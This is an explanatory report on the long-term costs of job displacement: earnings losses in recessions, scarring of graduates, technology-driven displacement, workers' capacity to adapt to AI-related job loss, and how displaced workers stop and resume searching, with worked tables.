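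The comparison is fair only if both groups would otherwise have had similar careers. Employers who dismiss a few people tend to pick the weaker workers, so economists study mass layoffs, in which a firm lays off perhaps a third of its staff and good workers lose their jobs too. They usually include only people who had been in the job for several years, since few of them were about to quit. They also compare each person's earnings with the same person's earnings years earlier, which removes any permanent difference in ability between the groups.

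*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992), a model for later research, used Pennsylvania earnings records from 1974 to 1986 to follow people who had spent at least six years with one firm and left it after 1979. Long-run losses for workers who left distressed firms averaged 25% of annual earnings. Their pay had started to fall before they left, so using their last year in the job as the baseline would understate the loss. Even those who found work in a similar industry had large losses.

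The 25% figure covers workers who continued to have earnings in Pennsylvania. About a fifth of the long-serving workers who left their firms never had earnings in the state again, and the study excludes them because nobody could tell who had retired, moved away or failed to find a job. Jacobson and colleagues found that age and sex made little difference to the losses, and that local labour-market conditions mattered more. In the 1980s, unemployment in western Pennsylvania was above 10%, while the east of the state shared in the growth of its neighbours.

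### Losses when unemployment is low and when it is high

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) extended the comparison to the whole country and to several business cycles. It used Social Security records for men aged 50 or under who had worked for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. It counted a layoff if the firm had shrunk by at least 30% over two years and did not quickly recover. It compared the laid-off men with similar men who stayed in their jobs that year and for the next two.

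In the first year, men displaced in a recession lost 39% of their previous earnings relative to the comparison group, compared with 25% for men displaced in an expansion. Ten to twenty years later, annual losses were still 15–20% for men displaced in a recession and about 10% for those displaced in an expansion.

Davis and von Wachter add up these losses, discounting later ones by 5% a year. The first year's loss counts in full, but a $1,000 loss ten years later counts as $614. The table gives the 20-year totals by the national unemployment rate at the time of the layoff, and shows what they amount to for a worker who was earning $60,000.

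| Unemployment rate at layoff | Loss in years of previous pay | Loss on a $60,000 salary | Share of expected earnings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 1.06 | $63,600 | 9.9% |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 | $93,600 | 10.9% |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 | $94,800 | 10.7% |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 | $124,200 | 14.4% |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | $169,200 | 19.8% |

On these averages, losing the same $60,000 job costs about $106,000 more in the worst labour market than in the best. More people also suffer such losses in recessions. Among the men who met the study's conditions, 1.9% lost their jobs in mass layoffs in 1980 and 5.0% in 1983.

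The top and bottom rows come from unusual periods. Unemployment was above 8% for only about two of the 26 years, all in the early 1980s, and the lowest row mostly reflects the boom of the late 1990s. A straight line fitted through all the years gives a gentler slope, in which each extra percentage point of unemployment adds 0.23 years of pay to the loss, or $13,800 on a $60,000 salary. Unemployment explains only about a quarter of the variation in losses between years.

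The estimated losses also depend on the comparison group. The larger estimates compare displaced men with men who stay in one job for three more years, who do better than average. Adding men who quit or lost their jobs in smaller layoffs to the comparison group cuts the estimated losses by about a quarter. Davis and von Wachter think the larger estimates are closer to the truth, partly because a method based on which firms had mass layoffs, regardless of who lost their job, gives very similar results.

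With unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, a worker laid off now would fall into the row of the table with the smallest losses. That may be too optimistic for people in occupations exposed to AI. Low unemployment in the late 1990s came with fast hiring, but Ahn and Carollo find that exposed workers now take longer to find jobs than they used to. If local conditions mattered in Pennsylvania, conditions within an occupation probably matter too, so an accountant looking for work when the market for accountants is weak could lose more than the table shows for the national unemployment rate.

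### Who loses most

Recessions made job loss costlier for every group that Davis and von Wachter examined. Women lost 1.3 years of previous pay if displaced in an expansion and 3.3 years in a recession. For men in their twenties, the figures were 1.7 and 4.0 years. The recession figure is so high partly because these men were still on low pay when they lost their jobs. Their recession loss was 22% of what they could have expected to earn over the next 20 years, about the same share as men in their forties lost over 15 years. Men in their fifties lost the largest share in a recession, 31% of expected earnings over ten years, but they lost 23% even in an expansion.

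Outcomes vary widely around these averages. In *Adjusters and Casualties*, Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) studied every closure of a workplace with at least 50 staff in West Germany between 2000 and 2005, a period of high unemployment. They compared each displaced worker with a weighted average of up to 20 similar people whose earnings had followed the same path before the closure. The most common result was a loss of only about three months' pay over five years. Nearly a quarter earned more than their comparison group, while a small minority had catastrophic losses that account for most of the average loss.

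Age, sex, education and other characteristics recorded before the closure explain less than 20% of the differences in workers' losses, so it is hard to predict who will need the most help. Most of the workers who recovered had changed employer, occupation or region straight away. Those with the worst losses moved less at first and then kept changing jobs for years. This does not prove that moving quickly prevents a loss, since people with good offers have good reason to move quickly.

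The pattern may be different in the United States. Davis and von Wachter report that the median loss among displaced workers in the Social Security records was about as large as the mean loss, which would be surprising if a small group accounted for most of the losses.

### Why earnings stay low

Time out of work explains most of the earnings loss at first, but much less of it later. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) separates hours from hourly pay using data from Washington State, which requires employers to report both. It covers workers who in 2008–10, during and just after the Great Recession, lost jobs they had held for at least six years. In the quarter after the layoff, these workers earned 49% less than the comparison group. Five years later they earned about 15% less, and roughly 70% of that loss came from lower hourly pay.

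Germany shows a similar shift. Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2022), in *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, paired each displaced man with a very similar man who had not lost his job. The displaced men worked 95 fewer days than their matches in the first year. Their daily wage fell by 8–9% and was still about 6% lower 15 years later. Among the men who still appeared in the employment or benefit records, lower wages accounted for about two thirds of the long-term loss in earnings.

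Displaced workers earn lower wages partly because they move to employers that pay less for the same kind of worker. Economists estimate these differences between employers from how people's pay changes when they switch employers. In Germany, displaced men moved to employers that paid about 6% less by this measure, and they barely made up the difference over the next 15 years. This difference accounts for roughly three quarters of their average wage loss.

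In Washington, the lost premium accounts for only 17% of the wage loss. About 70% of the displaced workers there went to employers that paid the same premium or a higher one, yet many still took large cuts in hourly pay. Another 57% of the loss came from losing a good match, meaning that the worker had been worth more to that employer than to others. An office manager who knows a firm's clients and systems may be an example. The remaining 26% includes lost seniority and any stigma of having been laid off.

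Part of the disagreement is because the German men came disproportionately from employers with high premiums, so they had more to lose. When Schmieder and colleagues recalculated their result as if their workers had moved between high- and low-paying employers in the same proportions as the Washington workers, the share explained by the premium fell from about 75% to 50%. The rest of the gap is unexplained. The samples also differ in that the main Washington estimates cover only people who claimed unemployment insurance at some point, and the Washington comparison workers had all been through a temporary layoff.

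### What makes the loss bigger in a downturn

The Washington study covers a single recession, so it cannot show which of these losses grow when the labour market weakens. The German study, which covers three decades, found that the short-term loss of earnings rose from 13% at the peak of the business cycle to 25% at the trough. When unemployment rose by two percentage points in a year, the typical wage loss went from about 7% to 13%. Different employers took on displaced workers in downturns, and moves to lower-paying employers explain about half of the extra wage loss. Changes in the kind of worker laid off, or in which firms made the layoffs, do not explain the increase.

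Longer job searches also contributed. The average time between jobs was normally a little over two months, but it doubled in recessions. Men who found a new job at once took an initial wage cut of about 5%, which mostly disappeared. For men who spent one to three months without work, the cut was about 10% at first and 6% five years later, and longer gaps brought larger losses.

People who search longer for work end up at lower-paying employers, and this explains about half of the link between a long search and low pay. Skills may also fade while people are not using them, which could explain some of the other half, but the evidence for this is weaker. Other possible explanations are that employers are suspicious of a long gap on a CV, or that people with poorer prospects take longer to find work.

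Another explanation is the "job ladder". People usually move up by leaving one employer for a better one. A layoff knocks them back to the bottom, and in a slump there are fewer openings to help them climb back up. Davis and von Wachter tested a standard model of this kind. It produced less than a quarter of the actual losses and almost no difference between good and bad years, so a slow climb does not explain the losses by itself.

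*Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* adds that employers in skilled occupations raise their hiring standards in recessions, which fits the rise in job requirements that Hershbein and Kahn found after 2007. The paper's model can reproduce both the size of the losses and their rise in downturns.

### The latest American survey

The long-run studies need decades of data, so they can't cover people who have lost their jobs since 2022. The Displaced Worker Survey, which the Census Bureau adds to its monthly household survey every two years, has much more recent data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years between January 2023 and December 2025. That is 746,000 more than in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023.

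By January 2026, 66.1% of displaced workers were working again, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had left the labour force. These shares had hardly changed since January 2024, but among people who had lost a full-time job and found another, the share earning at least as much as before fell from about 62% to about 49%. Some of that fall may reflect lower inflation, which makes it harder to match an old salary in dollar terms. Just over a quarter of this group were earning at least 20% less than before, according to detailed Bureau of Labor Statistics figures.

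Results were much worse after the Great Recession. In January 2010, 49% of the long-serving workers displaced in 2007–09 had a job, and 36% of those back in work had taken a pay cut of at least 20%. The survey has no comparison group and relies on people's memories of what they used to earn, so it tends to show smaller losses than official earnings records.

The survey does not ask whether AI was involved, and the industry figures don't clearly show whether it was. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 31.0% of people displaced from professional and technical services, which include law, accounting and computer consulting, were unemployed in January 2026, compared with 13.5% for manufacturing. But in the information sector, which is also highly exposed to AI, only 8.1% were unemployed. These groups are small (about 108,000 people in information), and some people had lost their jobs only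 weeks before the survey.

### Starting work in a recession

If AI mainly keeps young people from starting work, their closest historical parallel is people who entered the labour market in a recession. Economists call lasting damage to earnings or employment "scarring", whether it comes from losing a job or from starting work when jobs are scarce.

*The Long-Term Labor Market Consequences of Graduating from College in a Bad Economy* (Lisa Kahn, 2010) followed white American men who finished college between 1979 and 1989. Each extra percentage point of unemployment in the year they graduated lowered their starting wage by 6–7% and their wage 15 years later by about 2.5%. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz, 2012) found a much smaller and shorter loss among male graduates in Canada. It estimates that a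 five-point rise in unemployment cut earnings by about 9% at first, and that the loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten. The Canadian estimate is more reliable because it uses administrative records for far more graduates, but it may not apply directly to the United States.

The Canadian graduates recovered mainly by moving to better employers. Those with the strongest prospects, judged by their college and subject, recovered within a few years, while those with the weakest could suffer permanent losses. In *Unlucky Cohorts*, Hannes Schwandt and von Wachter (2019) studied Americans with and without degrees who started work between 1976 and 2015. They also found that losses lasted for years and were worst for disadvantaged groups, including people who had not finished high school.

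It is unclear whether AI would do more or less lasting damage to careers than a recession does. After a recession, employers start hiring again, and people who began in poor jobs can move to the ones they originally wanted. They could not recover this way if AI permanently removed the junior jobs in their chosen occupation. But a recession reduces hiring in almost every occupation, whereas young Americans' employment has been growing in those least exposed to AI. A graduate who cannot become a programmer today therefore has more alternatives than a graduate had in 2009. A recession would take away many of those alternatives if it arrived while entry to the exposed occupations was still blocked.

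### Job loss and mortality

Daniel Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) linked Pennsylvania employment records to death records and followed displaced workers for 20 years. According to Davis and von Wachter's summary of the study, death rates among men who lost stable jobs in the early 1980s rose by up to 100% just after the layoff. A 100% rise would mean, for example, eight deaths a year per 1,000 men instead of four. The effect shrank but was still present after 20 years. If it never disappeared, it would shorten the men's lives by 1 to 1.5 years.

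Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was close to a worst case, with a very deep recession and unusually large losses of earnings, so most layoffs probably do less harm. But studies in Sweden and Norway also found higher death rates in the years after a job loss. Both countries have universal health care and generous benefits, so losing health insurance cannot fully explain the higher death rates.

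## Do workers displaced by technology fare worse than others?

Americans who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking have, on average, done worse than other displaced workers. They took about a month longer to find work, and over the next ten years their earnings grew about 5 percentage points less. Those figures reflect the effects of technologies older than generative AI. Whether AI will have the same effect depends largely on how many other jobs still use the displaced workers' skills.

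### Why the old job may not exist elsewhere

When a payroll clerk's employer goes bankrupt, other firms still need payroll clerks, and one of them may pay nearly as much for her experience. If her employer instead replaces her with new payroll software, other firms can buy the same software, and she may have to take a lower-paid job that uses less of what she knows, perhaps as a receptionist.

Technology can hurt workers who lose their jobs even if the number of jobs in their occupation stays the same. Braxton and Taska (2023) argue in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* that it does so by changing the skills employers require. A draughtsman who never learned design software might keep his job and pay for years because his employer is happy with his work. Once he is laid off, he has to meet the standard for new recruits.

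Braxton and Taska's *Online Appendix* (2022) sets this out in a simple model. A well-paid occupation takes only workers above a certain level of skill. A new technology raises both the required skill and the pay. Displaced workers who meet the new requirement return to the occupation and earn more, while the rest move to a lower-paid one. If γ is the raise for those who return, η is the pay cut for those who move down, and π is the share who move down, displaced workers lose on average when

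π > γ / (η + γ).

If displaced workers who move down to lower-paid jobs take a 30% pay cut and the rest get a 10% raise, displaced workers lose on average when more than a quarter of them move down. If 40% do, the average loss is 6%.

### Software skills in job advertisements

Braxton and Taska measured technological change in each occupation by how much the share of job advertisements asking for computer or software skills rose between 2007 and 2017. The share rose in every broad group of occupations, with some of the largest increases in engineering and in business and finance, and some of the smallest in transport and food service.

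Braxton and Taska compared the rise in occupations' software requirements with the earnings of people in the Displaced Worker Survey. According to their summary of the study, workers lost the most when they came from occupations where these requirements had risen fastest, and this result was due to people who left those occupations. They attribute 45% of the overall fall in earnings after job loss to technological change.

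Employment in the fast-changing occupations on average did not grow or shrink relative to other occupations, and average pay in them rose. An occupation can therefore appear to be doing well in employment statistics while people laid off from it cannot return to it. Studies of AI that count jobs by occupation could miss this harm.

The 45% is not a forecast for AI. Software requirements make workers learn a new tool, whereas generative AI might do the task itself or make it easy enough for people with less training. The period includes the Great Recession, and Hershbein and Kahn found that employers' demand for computer skills rose most in the places the recession hit hardest. Some of the measured change may therefore have happened because employers became choosier when they had many applicants.

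### Moving down to a lower-paid occupation

Christopher Huckfeldt's *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* studies displaced workers in general and finds that most of the earnings loss falls on those who change occupation. Using a long-running household survey for 1968 to 1997, he compared displaced workers with people who had not lost a job in the previous ten years. Those who found work in a new occupation earned 42% less at first and were still about 10% behind after ten years. Those who stayed in their occupation earned 21% less at first, were 6% behind a year later, and then caught up.

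Huckfeldt also used the Displaced Worker Survey from 1984 to 2018 to study almost 25,000 people who had lost a full-time job and found another. Those who moved to a lower-paid occupation lost about 13% more of their weekly earnings than those who stayed in the same occupation. Those who moved to a higher-paid occupation did no worse than those who stayed.

In recessions, the share of re-employed workers who had moved down was about three percentage points higher, a modest rise given that more than a quarter moved down even in expansions. The share who had moved up did not increase. Recessions had a larger effect on the long-run earnings loss from moving down. Among people who had lost their jobs more than two years earlier, moving down reduced earnings by an extra 12% if they lost their jobs in an expansion and by about 18% if they lost them in a recession.

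These comparisons do not prove that changing occupation causes the loss, because people who cannot return to their old occupation may have had worse prospects anyway. They also do not isolate the effect of technology. In Huckfeldt's model, workers move into less skilled jobs in a slump because employers become more selective when hiring for skilled ones. Someone displaced by AI in a recession could find fewer jobs that use their skills and more selective employers for the jobs that remain.

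### Four decades of earlier technologies

In a research note in April 2026, Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, compared workers displaced by technology with other displaced workers. They followed more than 20,000 Americans, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (2026). They identified the occupations in which technology had cut employment most in each decade since 1980, and counted people who lost jobs in those occupations as displaced by technology.

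Workers displaced by technology took about one month longer to find a job than other displaced workers. Wallace reports in *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment* that their pay after inflation was more than 3% lower in their new jobs, while the loss for other displaced workers was negligible. Over ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. For example, if three workers each started at $50,000 and the one who was never displaced reached $60,000 in real pay after a decade, the one displaced for another reason would reach about $57,500 and the one displaced by technology about $55,000.

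Mei and Rindels attribute the difference mainly to the workers' next jobs, which tended to be more routine and to need fewer analytical and social skills. This agrees with the other two studies. The gap between technology-displaced and other displaced workers also widened in recessions, by about three weeks in time spent unemployed and by five percentage points in the risk of becoming unemployed again.

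The 5-point gap is more informative than the 10-point one because it compares people who all lost a job, but it still depends on a rough definition of technological displacement. A typist whose firm closed after losing its biggest customer would count as displaced by technology if typing jobs were disappearing nationally. This definition may be reasonable for studying how hard it is to find another typing job, but it does not show why she lost the first one.

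No one in the ten-year results lost a job to generative AI, because workers followed for ten years by 2026 must have lost their jobs by about 2016, before the technology was in use.

Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over the decade as other technology-displaced workers. Mei and Rindels take this as evidence against the worry that AI will hit new graduates hardest. But the young workers they studied already had jobs, whereas the evidence on AI so far mostly concerns young people who are not hired. These workers also recovered by moving into more analytical jobs, many of which language models can now partly do. Even so, people displaced between ages 25 and 35 built up less wealth, bought homes later and were less likely to be married at a given age than people who were never displaced.

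### Which exposed workers could adapt

Sam Manning, who helped to create the Eloundou exposure scores, and Tomás Aguirre have tried to estimate who would cope best with losing a job to AI. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of "adaptive capacity" for 356 occupations, which cover 96% of American workers. It has four parts:

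- the typical worker's savings, leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses and subtracting unsecured debt
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score
- how densely employment is packed into the places where people in the occupation live
- how similar the occupation's skills are to those used in other jobs, with more weight on large and growing occupations

Manning and Aguirre put the four parts on a common scale, average them with equal weights, and rank the occupations. A score of 14 means the average worker in the occupation has more adaptive capacity than 14% of American workers.

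| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97 | 79,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
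| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the US workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million (71%) are in occupations that score above the median for capacity to adapt to job loss, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter. These workers do mostly clerical and administrative work, and 86% of them are women.

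The index ranks workers against each other, so half would score above the median even if none could cope well with displacement. Savings also raise exposed workers' scores the most. The correlation between an occupation's AI exposure and its workers' savings is 0.59, compared with 0.23 for transferable skills. Savings can cover living costs during a long job search, but most of the studies that Manning and Aguirre review find that extra money has little effect on pay in the next job. The 26.5 million workers may therefore be better prepared for a period without work than for a permanent pay cut.

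The scores also don't capture differences within occupations. Manning and colleagues give the example of computer network architects, who score very high as a group. A 30-year-old with varied experience in San Francisco would probably cope better than a 56-year-old who has spent their whole career at one small company in a smaller city.

### Exposure is not the same as displacement

In *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, the economist Dimitris Papanikolaou (2025) comments on an earlier draft of that paper. He mainly objects that AI can take over some of an occupation's tasks without reducing demand for its workers. Automatic switching took over essentially all of a telephone operator's work, so the jobs disappeared. By contrast, a tool that files an economist's expense claims frees time for research and might even increase demand for economists. Two occupations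 with the same average exposure can therefore fare differently, depending on whether the exposure is spread across all their tasks or confined to a few.

Manning and Aguirre agree that exposure does not predict displacement, and present their index as a guide to what would happen if displacement occurred.

Papanikolaou's second objection is that workers can lose out even when their occupation does well. He relies on *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023), which used patents and individual earnings records to study the United States from 1980 to 2010. Some technologies increased demand for an occupation, yet the earnings of people already working in it fell modestly while newcomers' earnings rose. The falls were largest among older workers and those with relatively high pay for their occupation, whose skills may have been tied to the old way of working.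 So an accountant who scores well for savings on the index could still lose a lot if AI makes the most valuable part of her experience obsolete.

He also questions how the index is built. It leaves out housing, which is the main form of saving for many households. Young workers may find it easier to change occupation, but they have more future earnings at stake. He would weight the four parts by how much each has helped displaced workers in practice, instead of equally.

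### When many similar workers lose their jobs at once

The index draws on studies of workers who lost their jobs in local events such as plant closures, while similar jobs survived elsewhere. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the index may work best when displacement is fairly isolated. If AI displaced workers in a group of related occupations at the same time, the number of suitable jobs left could matter more than workers' characteristics.

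The measure of transferable skills shows the problem. For occupation i it is

Tᵢ = Σⱼ Eⱼ(1 + gⱼ)sᵢⱼ / Σⱼ Eⱼ(1 + gⱼ),

where Eⱼ is employment in another occupation j, gⱼ is its projected growth over ten years, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two occupations' skills. Suppose a secretary could move to either of two equally large occupations, one with a similarity of 0.9 and the other 0.5. With no growth in either, her score is 0.70. If the more similar occupation is projected to lose half its jobs, the score falls to 0.63. But the formula takes no account of the people who used to hold those jobs and would now be competing with her for the rest.

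A secretary's skills are useful in other clerical jobs, but many of those are highly exposed too. The same is true of web developers, software testers and information security analysts, although all three score 97. Living in a dense labour market might not help them much. The San Francisco Bay Area has a dense labour market and many well-paid technical workers, but benefit claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than half there. Savings would still help, but they would have to last longer.

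The seriousness of the problem depends on how many workers are displaced and how quickly. Goldman Sachs has estimated that AI could displace 6% to 7% of American workers, about 11 million people, over a decade. Spread evenly, that would be 1.1 million a year, about the same as the total number of long-serving workers displaced each year between 2023 and 2025. The labour market could absorb them more easily if they came from many occupations over ten years than if most were office workers who lost their jobs in one recession.

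Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Labor, Despite AI*. They used an economic model to simulate 20 years of AI progress, including a ninefold increase in exposure and a 90% fall in the cost of adopting AI. Even these extreme changes did not cause widespread displacement, and long-run unemployment stayed below 6.5%, because workers in the model retrain. A rate of 6.5% would still be 2.5 percentage points above the rate in November 2026, or roughly 4 million more unemployed people in today's labour force. The result also depends on people being able to retrain for jobs that employers want to fill, which real programmes have not always achieved.

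### People who say they lost a job to AI

In a national survey of 1,000 Americans who had lost a job within the past five years, however, those who blamed AI were more likely to have found new work than those who gave other reasons, and they found it faster. This would be surprising if AI had destroyed demand for their skills.

But the people who blamed AI were more likely than others who lost jobs to work in computer occupations, live in cities and know a lot about AI, all of which could help someone find a job whatever caused the layoff. To isolate the effect of losing a job to AI, a study would need to compare them with similar people, such as programmers in the same city whose employers had closed for unrelated reasons.

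Workers may also be wrong about why they lost their jobs. Someone who uses AI every day can see that it does parts of their job, and may blame it for a layoff that had more to do with interest rates. Hartley, Jolevski, Melo and Moore, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More optimistic results on AI and job markets* (2026), find that workers see a greater risk of displacement when they learn from using AI that it can do key tasks in their job. Others may not know that AI took over their work. If they then struggle to find another job, the survey counts them as displaced for other reasons, which makes AI displacement look milder than it is.

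Timing could also distort the comparison. Layoffs that people blame on AI are probably more recent than the others, since few firms used generative AI five years ago. Someone who lost a job six months ago and is back at work must have found the new one within six months, while someone displaced four years ago could have searched for two years. So among people who have found work, the more recent group would have shorter searches on average, even if its chances of finding a job were no better. But recent job losers have had less time to find work, so timing cannot explain why more of those who blamed AI were working again.

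Workers who return to work quickly can also take a large pay cut. Everyone in Huckfeldt's Displaced Worker Survey sample was back in full-time work, including those who had moved to a lower-paid occupation.

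## Why do some displaced workers stop looking, and do they come back?

Displaced workers usually stop looking when they have another way to support themselves and little chance of finding a job worth taking. Many return once employers are hiring again, but after the 2007–09 recession their return took most of a decade. Older workers and people in places that have lost their main industry are less likely to return. All of this evidence comes from recessions and import competition, not from AI.

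### The decision to keep searching

In the simplest economic account, people keep looking for work as long as

p × V > c,

where p is the chance that a month of searching leads to a job, V is what the job would be worth to them over and above not working, and c is what a month of searching costs in money, time and disappointment. If the job would pay w a month and last T months, and not working is worth b a month, then V is roughly T × (w − b).

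Suppose a bookkeeper in her early sixties loses her job. She values life without work at $2,000 a month, expects a new job to last 20 months, and finds a month of searching as bad as losing $1,000. The table shows when she would keep looking.

| Monthly chance of a job | Monthly pay on offer | Expected gain from a month's search | Keeps looking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $3,000 | $4,000 | Yes |
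| 10% | $3,000 | $2,000 | Yes |
| 20% | $2,400 | $1,600 | Yes |
| 10% | $2,400 | $800 | No |

A worker might keep looking for a job if a weak market halved her chances of finding one, or if her next job would pay 20% less, but give up if she faced both. Workers displaced by technology in a recession could easily face both, because jobs are scarce and many have to move to a lower-paid occupation.

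A better alternative to working has the same effect as lower pay. If the bookkeeper could draw a pension worth another $600 a month, but only while she is not working, V would fall just as it does when pay drops to $2,400. Disability benefits work in much the same way. For a parent or carer, b includes the cost of the care they would have to buy if they worked, and for a young person it may include the value of going back to college. A partner's income continues whether or not the displaced worker finds a job, but it makes the extra money from a job less urgent.

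Workers with no savings and rent to pay can't afford to stop looking, however poor the odds, and unemployment benefits usually require recipients to search. People may also stop too early because they misjudge their chances, as when a translator wrongly believes that AI has taken all the work. Some may stop only temporarily, since it can make sense to wait for a better job market.

### What a long search does to the chance of a job

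The longer people have been unemployed, the less likely they are to find work, a pattern economists call duration dependence. In *Are the Long-Term Unemployed on the Margins of the Labor Market?*, Krueger, Cramer and Cho (2014) report that in 2004–06, when the US labour market was fairly normal, 29% of people who had been unemployed for up to 26 weeks found a job each month, compared with 16% of those unemployed longer.

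The average chance of finding work can fall the longer a group has been unemployed, even if nobody's own chances change. Suppose half of a group of job seekers have a 40% chance of finding work each month and the other half have a 10% chance. The average is 25% at first, but after six months most of the stronger candidates have found jobs and the average for those left is about 12%. Krueger and colleagues tested this explanation as far as their data allowed. Based on education, experience, previous occupation and similar characteristics, they would have expected about 25% of the long-term unemployed to find work each month, but only 16% did. The gap could come from employers avoiding them, from people searching less as they become discouraged, or from weaknesses that employers can see but survey data don't record.

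For *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions* (2013), Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo sent 12,054 made-up résumés to 3,040 real job advertisements in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. They randomly assigned each applicant either a current job or a period of unemployment lasting from one to 36 months. Employers called back about 7% of applicants who had been out of work for one month and about 4% of those who had been out for eight. After eight months, additional time out of work made almost no difference.

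The penalty for a long time out of work was weaker where jobs were scarcer. Unemployment averaged 9.4% across the cities, and in a city about 2.5 points above that, the link between time out of work and callbacks nearly vanished. Kroft and colleagues' explanation is that when jobs are plentiful, a long gap suggests to employers that others have met the applicant and said no, whereas when jobs are scarce, many good workers have long gaps. If skills just faded with time, the penalty should not depend so much on the local market.

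This does little to help someone displaced in a recession, because employers in high-unemployment cities called back fewer applicants to begin with. It may matter more now, because US unemployment is lower than it was in any of the 100 cities during the experiment. If the pattern holds, employers may currently be quite suspicious of a long gap in employment. Because the economy is strong, they could see an accountant who has been searching for ten months as a weak candidate, even if her search has taken that long because firms in her field have stopped hiring.

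A similar experiment by Farber, Silverman and von Wachter (2015), reported in *Factors Determining Callbacks to Job Applications by the Unemployed*, found that the length of unemployment made no difference to callbacks. They sent out applications from experienced, college-educated women for administrative support jobs. Applicants aged 50 or over received fewer callbacks, as did those who had taken a lower-level job in the meantime. Kroft and colleagues' applicants were much younger, at 27 on average. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in field experiments, warns in its summary *Dependence Duration and Labor Market Conditions* that Kroft and colleagues' result may not apply to older job seekers.

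Farber, Herbst and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, reported in *Whom Do Employers Want?* (2019), with applicants from a wider range of ages. Applicants who had been unemployed for 52 weeks received fewer callbacks than the rest, but spells of up to 24 weeks made no difference. Age did not explain why the earlier studies disagreed, and Farber and colleagues could not reconcile them. Both Kroft's experiment and this one suggest that a year without work counts against an applicant, but it is unsettled whether the first six months do.

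These experiments tested applications for the kinds of jobs that are now highly exposed to AI, such as clerical work and customer service. But they measured only callbacks, so they don't capture jobs that people find through friends or former colleagues.

### Where the long-term unemployed end up

Krueger and colleagues followed people through the Current Population Survey, which interviews the same households again a year later. Of those who had been unemployed for more than six months at some point in 2008–12, 36% had a job 15 months later, 30% were unemployed and 34% were outside the labour force. Only 11% had steady full-time work, meaning they had worked full-time for four months in a row. Among the short-term unemployed, about 50% had a job 15 months later and 14% had steady full-time work.

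The results are much worse than you would expect from the monthly figures. If 10% of the long-term unemployed found work each month, and that chance stayed constant, 79% would have found a job at some point in the 15 months. Many of those jobs evidently did not last. Some never existed, because people sometimes answer the interviewer wrongly one month and correctly the next, and this is recorded as a change of status.

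The short-term unemployed found jobs faster in states with low unemployment, but the long-term unemployed found jobs and left the labour force at much the same rates whether state unemployment was low or high.

Older unemployed workers are more likely to be out of work for a long time. According to Issues in Labor Statistics (2010), a Bureau of Labor Statistics series, 39% of older unemployed workers in 2009 had been jobless for at least 27 weeks, compared with 33% of prime-age workers and 23% of young workers. But the long-term unemployed in 2013 were very similar to the short-term unemployed in education and previous occupation, which makes it less likely that they were stuck because they had trained for the wrong jobs.

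The share of unemployed people who leave the labour force each month falls in recessions, although the simple search model predicts that people will give up more readily when jobs are scarce. Among the long-term unemployed, it dropped by roughly ten percentage points in both the early-2000s and 2008–09 recessions, and rose again as the economy recovered. Recessions put more people with a strong attachment to work out of a job, but Krueger and colleagues find that such differences in who is unemployed account for only 18% of the variation. Longer unemployment benefits, which Congress usually provides in a recession, probably account for some of the rest, and families may also have more need of a wage.

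Displaced workers who stop looking therefore tend to do so late. In *How Tight Is the Labor Market?*, a 2015 NBER lecture, Krueger reported that the long-term unemployed were again leaving the labour force at a rising rate as the recovery went on.

### 1,000 displaced workers in two labour markets

Official flow data allow a rough estimate of how the state of the job market affects the number of displaced workers who leave the labor force. The calculation below, which is an illustration and not a forecast, follows 1,000 workers who have just lost their jobs. It uses the rates for October 2026 and then those in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Status Flows, March 2009* (2009), when unemployment was about 8.5% and rising.

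| Share who, each month, | Tight market (October 2026) | Slack market (March 2009) |
|---|---|---|
| go from unemployment to a job | 26.2% | 17.2% |
| go from unemployment to outside the labour force | 21.9% | 19.3% |
| go from outside the labour force to a job | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| go from outside the labour force to unemployment | 1.7% | 3.2% |

In the tight market, 262 of the 1,000 find work in the first month, 219 stop looking and 519 keep searching. The next month, the same rates apply to the 519 still searching, while 4.8% of the 219 who stopped looking take a job and 1.7% start looking again. These steps repeat for 12 months, on the assumption that everyone who finds a job keeps it.

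| To the nearest ten | Tight, after 6 months | Slack, after 6 months | Tight, after 12 months | Slack, after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In work | 620 | 520 | 740 | 670 |
| Looking for work | 30 | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| Outside the labour force | 350 | 390 | 250 | 300 |

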